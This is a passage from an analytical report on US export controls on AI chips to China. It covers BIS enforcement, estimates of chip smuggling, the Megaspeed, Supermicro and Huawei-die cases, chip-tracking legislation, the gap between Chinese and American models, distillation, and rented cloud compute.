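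Governments have responded mainly by changing what they buy. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for cloud services worth up to €180 million, in which it scores bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law. In January 2026 the French government said it would replace American video-calling services with its own throughout the civil service by 2027.

An order to cut off a whole allied country would be a far larger step than sanctions on one official. It would badly damage American cloud companies, and Microsoft has promised to fight any such order in court. But the November rule shows that Washington will use rented computing as a tool of policy. Buying from a European cloud provider removes only part of the risk, because the provider's AI services would probably still run on Nvidia chips, and replacing those chips would depend on Washington continuing to allow their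 export.

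## Can the bans be enforced?

Singapore and Malaysia have told companies to respect American chip controls, but BIS and the sellers do most of the work of catching violators, and some chips get past both. On 3 December Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believes "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Since Nvidia, the main seller, accepts that smuggling happens, the argument is now about how much reaches China and whether better enforcement could keep that amount small enough for the bans to matter.

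### How BIS finds and punishes violations

BIS depends on exporters to screen their own customers. It publishes lists of "red flags", facts about a buyer that should make a seller stop and ask questions. Examples include a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A seller that ignores a red flag may break the law. Screening works badly when the buyer has prepared good answers, or when the seller wants the sale too much to ask hard questions. American prosecutors allege that smugglers used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never dealt in property, to send 400 Nvidia A100s to China.

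BIS also uses export declarations, bank reports, intelligence and tips, and it can hold a suspicious shipment at the port. Its most direct method is the end-use check, in which an officer visits the buyer before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the business is real, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there. BIS made roughly 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, covering every kind of product in dozens of countries. Officers need the host government's consent, which is hardest to get in China. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can put a buyer on a warning list if the government blocks a check for 60 days, and can move the buyer to the Entity List after another 60 days.

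BIS can fine violators up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 (the 2025 figure), whichever is larger, for each violation. In 2023 it fined Seagate, an American hard disk maker, $300 million for selling to Huawei. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump, and an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. They did not explain how they calculated the increase. Eighteen times the $300 million Seagate fine alone would be $5.4 billion, so they were probably not comparing total fines.

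Whether penalties deter smugglers depends on the profit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a dealer who sold chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price for $103 million, a margin of $53 million. Such a deal stops being worthwhile if:

chance of punishment × loss if punished > chance of escape × profit

With a 25 per cent chance of punishment, the loss would have to exceed $159 million (0.75 × 53 ÷ 0.25). A fine of twice the transaction's value, $206 million, would be enough. But BIS can collect it only from a company with assets or customers that American authorities can reach, and a shell company in Kuala Lumpur can close and reopen under another name.

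BIS has few people for this work. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, which has to pay for licensing as well as enforcement. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region most known smuggling routes run through.

### The estimate of 660,000

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

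Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways and then combined the results. One estimate follows chips out of the legitimate supply chain:

1. The researchers collected alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. These came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. They reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for shipments that never arrived.
3. They divided the remainder by the share of all smuggling that they think has come to light. Their median for this share is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

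This gives a median of about 530,000. The last step affects the estimate most. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If they were a quarter of the total, the total would be 520,000. If they were a tenth, it would be 1.3 million, and if they were 80 per cent, it would be about 160,000.

The other estimate is based on dealers in China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and dealers advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). It allowed for larger dealers during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, when the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in smuggled sales, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000.

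The weakest number is the 25 per cent. Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI was guided partly by tax evasion, of which investigators detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, with about 33 per cent. The list of cases is also lopsided. Two of them, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, supply nearly all the volume:

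(141,000 + 111,000) ÷ 282,000 = 89%

No court had ruled on the Megaspeed or Supermicro allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate. If Megaspeed's missing chips are elsewhere and only half of the Supermicro servers arrived, the known cases would fall to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, which seems too confident given how much depends on these allegations.

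Agreement with other estimates is only mildly reassuring because the estimates share sources. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, well inside Epoch AI's range, but he started from a CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same CNAS work. Epoch AI's own two methods also share several cases and press reports. The evidence is good enough to show that more than a few chips have got past the bans, but not to show whether the number is large or enormous.

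### Servers that went missing

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged several people connected with Supermicro, including an executive, but not the company itself. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia that was supposed to use them itself, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Brokers allegedly sent $510 million worth in April and May 2025 alone. According to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to store or run so many machines, which is the kind of red flag that BIS tells sellers to look for. The defendants also allegedly set out non-working copies of the servers for inspectors to see.

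Megaspeed's rise was unusually fast. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 graphics processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, as Bloomberg reported and Epoch AI quotes. That is almost twenty times BIS's annual budget. Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000:

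136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors unaccounted for

The missing processors might be in warehouses or at sites that Nvidia did not catalogue, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

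According to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, some newspapers connected the pause with Nvidia's general counsel approaching investigators in August 2025. The two departments presented the handover as the next step after the inspection. But their statement does not date the handover or mention the lawyer, so it does not settle whether the newspapers were right.

The evidence since then is suggestive. In early 2026 Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks and no graphics processors, according to Soeriaatmadja's *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). In November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. If the report is right, banned chips reached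 Shanghai, but not necessarily through Megaspeed.

On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for every item. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion (quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*), but did not say that any diversion had occurred. BIS also did not explain how the seven were connected, though 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) reports that three of them gave adjoining units in one Johor shopping complex as addresses. One of the others, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba has promised a legal challenge and says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

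Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and by late November prosecutors had announced no charges against it. Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed the company was diverting chips. The listing came 17 months after the inspection and after Nvidia had stopped supplying the company, so it mostly affected other firms. The data centre operator DayOne dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers are still checking whether that unit sent chips abroad.

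### The dies that reached Huawei

Huawei obtained even more computing power without smuggling a finished chip. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies (unpackaged pieces of silicon that each hold a processor) from TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo because the die matched Sophgo's design. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

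The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two dies and performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

2,000,000 dies ÷ 2 × (1,500 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 760,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei loses some processors, perhaps a quarter, in packaging. Even so, the dies it got from one deceived manufacturer may provide nearly as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, which does not count those dies.

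Huawei kept the dies despite the US response. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List and issued the "bright-line rules" (BIS, 2025), which now require foundries to count a chip's transistors or know its designer. Reuters reported that April that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

### Chips that report their location

The remedy with most support in Congress is to make chips prove where they are. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

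maximum distance = reply time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur. A response from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look nearer only if someone extracts the key. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the seller would then at least know which customer to visit.

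The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. It already offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool is much less useful against smuggling by customers, because they control the monitoring.

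Nvidia has raised a more serious objection to built-in controls, arguing that hidden access or "kill switches" would give hackers a way in and make foreign buyers distrust American chips. Its fear of losing customers is reasonable, since China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged tracking functions in its H20 chip. A location check, however, doesn't require any power to read a customer's data or switch off the chip, and a buyer in Malaysia who refused one would be asking the US government to take his word for where the chips are.

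The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Commerce could choose location signals, but inspections or company statements would also qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections give a smuggler time to prepare. The alleged Supermicro deception supports her objection, and suggests that inspectors need to arrive unannounced and test machines rather than just count them. Company statements would add very little, because Megaspeed and Supermicro's buyer could have signed them too.

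The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and related measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The text includes the Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days, but both chambers still had to vote on it and the President had to sign it.

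### Informants and inspectors

Location checks would not help with chips already sold without them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips produce. For a $300 million fine like Seagate's, the reward would be $30 million to $90 million, enough to tempt a warehouse manager or a salesman who knows where the servers went. Rewards would work best against companies with assets in the United States. If BIS can't collect a fine from an intermediary that has disappeared, the informant gets nothing, so Congress might have to fund some rewards separately.

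More inspectors would help with the existing stock of chips as well as new shipments. If posting an officer abroad cost $500,000 a year, a hundred would cost $50 million, about 1 per cent of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware. Host governments would still have to let them in, and Malaysia's government, which wants Chinese investors, may not welcome frequent surprise visits by American agents. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls, but Jensen Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. He has a point, since Nvidia cannot search a warehouse or arrest anyone, but it can refuse to sell to a buyer who has not accounted for its last delivery.

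### How much leakage the bans can bear

Scott told the same hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). No enforcement agency could stop every chip. If the aim is to deny the Chinese military any use of advanced chips, the bans have already failed, because a few thousand chips are enough to run capable models and smugglers have moved far more than that.

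If the aim is to keep China behind in total computing power, the bans can tolerate a good deal. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the time that smuggling gains for China is:

months gained = 7 × log₂(computing power with smuggled chips ÷ computing power without them)

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025.

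| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Power with smuggling ÷ power without | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.24 | 2 |
| 660,000 | 1.55 | 4 |
| 1,600,000 | 2.33 | 9 |

Losing four months would shorten the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, but leave most of it. Losing nine months could remove three-quarters of a 12-month lead. These figures refer to chip supply, and a lag in chips does not necessarily produce an equal lag in models.

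Smuggling also has to grow no faster than the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000, which roughly matched global growth. If the two keep growing at the same rate, the time China gains will stay about the same. Another failure like the one at TSMC would add roughly as much computing power as years of smuggling.

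BIS would gain most by watching the largest buyers and the foundries. A college student in Epoch AI's list of smugglers moved six chips, while Megaspeed alone has to account for 50,000. Journalists and investigators find big schemes more easily, so small dealers may handle a larger share of the trade than the list suggests. But a data centre with tens of thousands of processors needs a building, a power supply and a large delivery of servers. An inspector can check all three before Nvidia ships the next order.

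## Has a shortage of chips slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, yet their best models are only months behind the best American models. Whether the chip bans have slowed Chinese AI depends on why the models are so close, and on whether a country's best model is the right thing to measure.

### How much computing power China has

The Chinese government publishes no detailed count of AI chips. In 2026 ChinaTalk tried to work out the total in two ways. The first article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the chips that Chinese companies could use by each route:

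| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

That total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer. The total also leaves out the smallest Chinese chipmakers and does not subtract chips that have burned out.

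In a speech posted on the website of China's National Data Administration, an official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). If the official meant 16-bit operations, the usual basis for Chinese statistics, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

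The second article estimates the total from the work that Chinese chips have to do. ChinaTalk reckons that answering users keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. It assumes that chips assigned to this work are busy 55 per cent of the time, adds 128,000 for training, and then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 ≈ 560,000

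560,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The two analysts compared results only after finishing, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The 20 per cent is a guess based on conversations. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent, 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle time twice, because the 560,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. On average, about 271,000 H100-equivalents are working, and dividing that number by 20 per cent gives only 1.4 million.

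Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. It puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, and finds that this share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about five million. The Chinese total includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, so it leaves out those from smaller Chinese designers, as well as smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk counts 1.16 million for the same three brands, but most of its numbers come from Epoch AI.

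China's largest sites are small by American standards too. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relies partly on satellite images of the cooling equipment. In November, Epoch AI calculated that this was 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. It expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. The size of a site matters most for training, because the chips used for it work best close together.

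### How far Chinese models trail

The leading Chinese models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM). All three publish their models' weights, so most researchers compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index for general ability, described in Epoch AI (2026), and another for cybersecurity, which appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Two governments run their own tests. The American testers belong to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which published CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The British AI Security Institute reported its results in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

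| Source | Date | Chinese or open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 |

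Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models two months older. CAISI, using a list of tests it had fixed in advance, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. On a published set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. On an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs from one computer language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

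Percentages can make a large difference in ability look small. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent. On one of CAISI's mathematics competitions, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored about 96 per cent, so the test could hardly separate them. CAISI's overall scale avoids this by giving more credit for tasks that few models can solve. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on it and V4 Pro 800, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten:

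10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The gap also depends on the ability tested. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the strongest American models. The gap in cyber ability may be closing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model built complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview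 had five months earlier.

These comparisons mostly use models the public can buy. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their lead is probably longer than these comparisons show.

### Why the gap is smaller than the shortage

If a country's models depended only on its computing power, China would be further behind. The rest of the world has about 17.2 million H100-equivalents to China's 2.8 million, and the world's total doubles about every seven months:

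7 × log₂(17.2 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 18 months

One possible reason China has made up for much of that shortfall is that the bans have been weakly enforced and have gaps in coverage. Smuggled and rented chips make up 52 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, so without them China would have less than half its current computing power. To that extent, the small gap shows that the bans leaked and is little guide to what a tighter ban would do.

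The bans may also work slowly, because chips stay useful for years and Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 H800s before October 2023 and 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations expect China's shortage to get worse because its demand is growing faster than Huawei can raise production. They calculate that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. That many H200s would more than double ChinaTalk's total.

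So far the gap between models is not growing, which suggests that the effect is not building up. Epoch AI found an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The restriction on renting chips abroad took effect in November 2026, too late to affect any of these results.

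Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. Kimi K3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, which divides the model into many parts and sends each token to a few of them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (mostly weights) but uses only 104 billion for any one token. The usual estimate of training work is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used for training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes 35 trillion tokens, which puts the training run at a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 27 times as many operations.

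Fortune (2026) suggests that export controls helped to teach Chinese companies this kind of efficiency. Scarcity is a good reason to develop more efficient methods, but they close the gap only if American companies don't adopt them too. Americans can read DeepSeek's papers, and Amodei's argument that everyone uses efficiency gains to build better models applies to them as well. The best counter-argument comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors. According to Momentum Works (2026), which translated parts of it, Liang said of his American rivals that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability".

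### Learning from American models

A cheaper way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one:

1. The developer sends the better model a large number of questions, especially hard ones in coding, mathematics and the use of software tools.
2. It keeps the good answers, with the reasoning steps if it can get them, and discards the rest.
3. It trains its own model to give similar answers.

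This saves the developer the long search for good solutions, which the other company has already paid for in chips and expert labour.

American labs forbid rivals from using their models this way and try to keep Chinese users out. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic has a similar ban. Customers can still buy access through resellers or open accounts under false names. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to gain access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

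At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the 35 trillion that Cunningham assumes for K3. That is too little text for distillation to replace the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from ordinary text. Distillation can do much more in the later stages, where a few good worked examples may teach a model to finish a difficult task.

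Outsiders find it hard to tell how much a particular model owes to distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment. A model can also come to resemble another without distillation, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results in hacking. That would make sense if American safeguards had blocked the relevant questions, leaving no answers to train K3 on.

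If distillation explains much of why the gap is small, chips still matter, because Chinese developers are benefiting from training runs that American companies did on far larger fleets of chips. They also cannot copy a model until they have access to it. The House committee's chairmen write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap, but the volume of text in Anthropic's complaint is too small to support that as a full explanation. Chinese laboratories also publish original work on efficiency that their American rivals read.

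### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the company that both sides cite most. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of work on H800s. It used 2,048 of them:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which comes to $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure was used to claim that the controls had failed. But the H800 had been legal to buy, so V3 is mainly evidence that BIS's first limits were badly drawn. The figure also leaves out earlier experiments. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's computing. If that holds for V3, the whole programme took at least 14 million chip-hours, which would have occupied the same 2,048 chips for more than nine months.

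V3 and its successor R1 brought DeepSeek very close to the American leaders. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, appeared in April 2026 and trailed by eight months on CAISI's tests. However, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

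The leaked transcript includes a reason for the larger gap. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes minutes of the meeting, in which Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to "differences in computing power resources". He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, so it must have developed V4 with fewer. OpenAI had about 85 times as many at the end of 2025.

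Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) reported that the company suspended a fundraising round days after the comments spread, which suggests that it took the leak seriously. Liang was speaking to people whose money would buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. His estimate of the gap is longer than the US government's.

Elsewhere in the transcript, though, Liang told investors that American companies' main lead was in high-quality data annotated by experts, and that China's progress there was limited by time rather than by "money or cards". He expected Chinese companies to solve most of that problem within a year.

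ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also notes his remark that DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than its competitors do because it can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

DeepSeek is also short of money. It raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in May 2026, less than a quarter of the cost of OpenAI's Abilene site. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. Without export controls, DeepSeek could buy better chips, but it still could not afford a fleet as large as those of its American rivals. ByteDance and Alibaba are much richer, so the controls probably restrict them more.

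### Building the best model, serving users and running experiments

A shortage affects these three jobs differently. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could do a training run of K3's size in about 49 days, though it could take from 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in five days. A six-week delay hardly matters to a company that releases a major model once or twice a year.

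It matters much more for larger models. Liang reportedly said that the biggest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, nearly eight times as many as K3. With the same amount of training text, the Huawei chips would need more than a year:

49 days × (800 ÷ 104) ≈ 377 days

Chinese developers can stay close to the leading developers as long as clever design keeps models small. The chip shortage will hurt them more if the next advances require much larger models.

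A shortage of computing power has already affected users. Moonshot stopped selling new Kimi subscriptions in July 2026, days after releasing K3, because demand was nearing the limit of its capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) quotes the company as promising "all available computing resources" to existing subscribers. American companies have also rationed popular products, so this episode alone doesn't prove that the bans were to blame. But an American company can order more of the best chips, while Moonshot has to rely on legal imports, Chinese suppliers or foreign data centres.

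Publishing the weights avoids part of this problem. An American company that downloads a Chinese model runs it on its own or rented chips, so the model can spread without using any of China's computing power. The House committees examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. But the developer usually earns little when others run its model, and it doesn't see how customers use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback. A company that has to turn subscribers away loses some of that feedback as well as revenue.

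Experiments are the easiest thing to cut when chips run short. Suppose two laboratories each reserve a quarter of their chips for experiments, and each experiment needs 100 chips. A laboratory with 20,000 chips can run 50 experiments at once. One with 400,000 can run 1,000, so it can try many more ideas before choosing a design for its next model. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek lets its researchers spend about half their time on their own projects, but only if computing power is available.

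Liang played down this problem too, saying that early research into new ways of learning needs ideas and very few chips. He may be right about the first test of an idea, but testing whether it still works in a large model takes thousands of chips. Chinese laboratories do not publish how many promising ideas they have had to leave untested.

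## What happens when Chinese companies cannot rent chips abroad?

A Chinese laboratory that is short of chips at home can rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Japan or Norway. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies. On 19 November 2026, BIS brought the larger rentals under its licensing system.

### Why renting was legal

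Export law deals with goods that cross borders, and renting out a chip does not move it. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreigner could use software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

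The chip bans did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. From October 2023 a company headquartered in China needed a licence to take delivery of advanced AI chips anywhere, so ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could not fill its own building in Malaysia with H100s without one. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS could have prevented this by attaching conditions to chip exports, but did not. BIS had less power over data centres inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in America too, though Tan thinks they mostly preferred other countries, where the US government is less able to monitor them.

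Even companies on the Entity List could rent chips, because a listing restricts only the goods a company may receive. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition company that BIS had listed in 2019, was renting Nvidia A100s (relayed in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*).

### Who rented what

Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot quotes a data centre executive in Singapore who called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the export rules.

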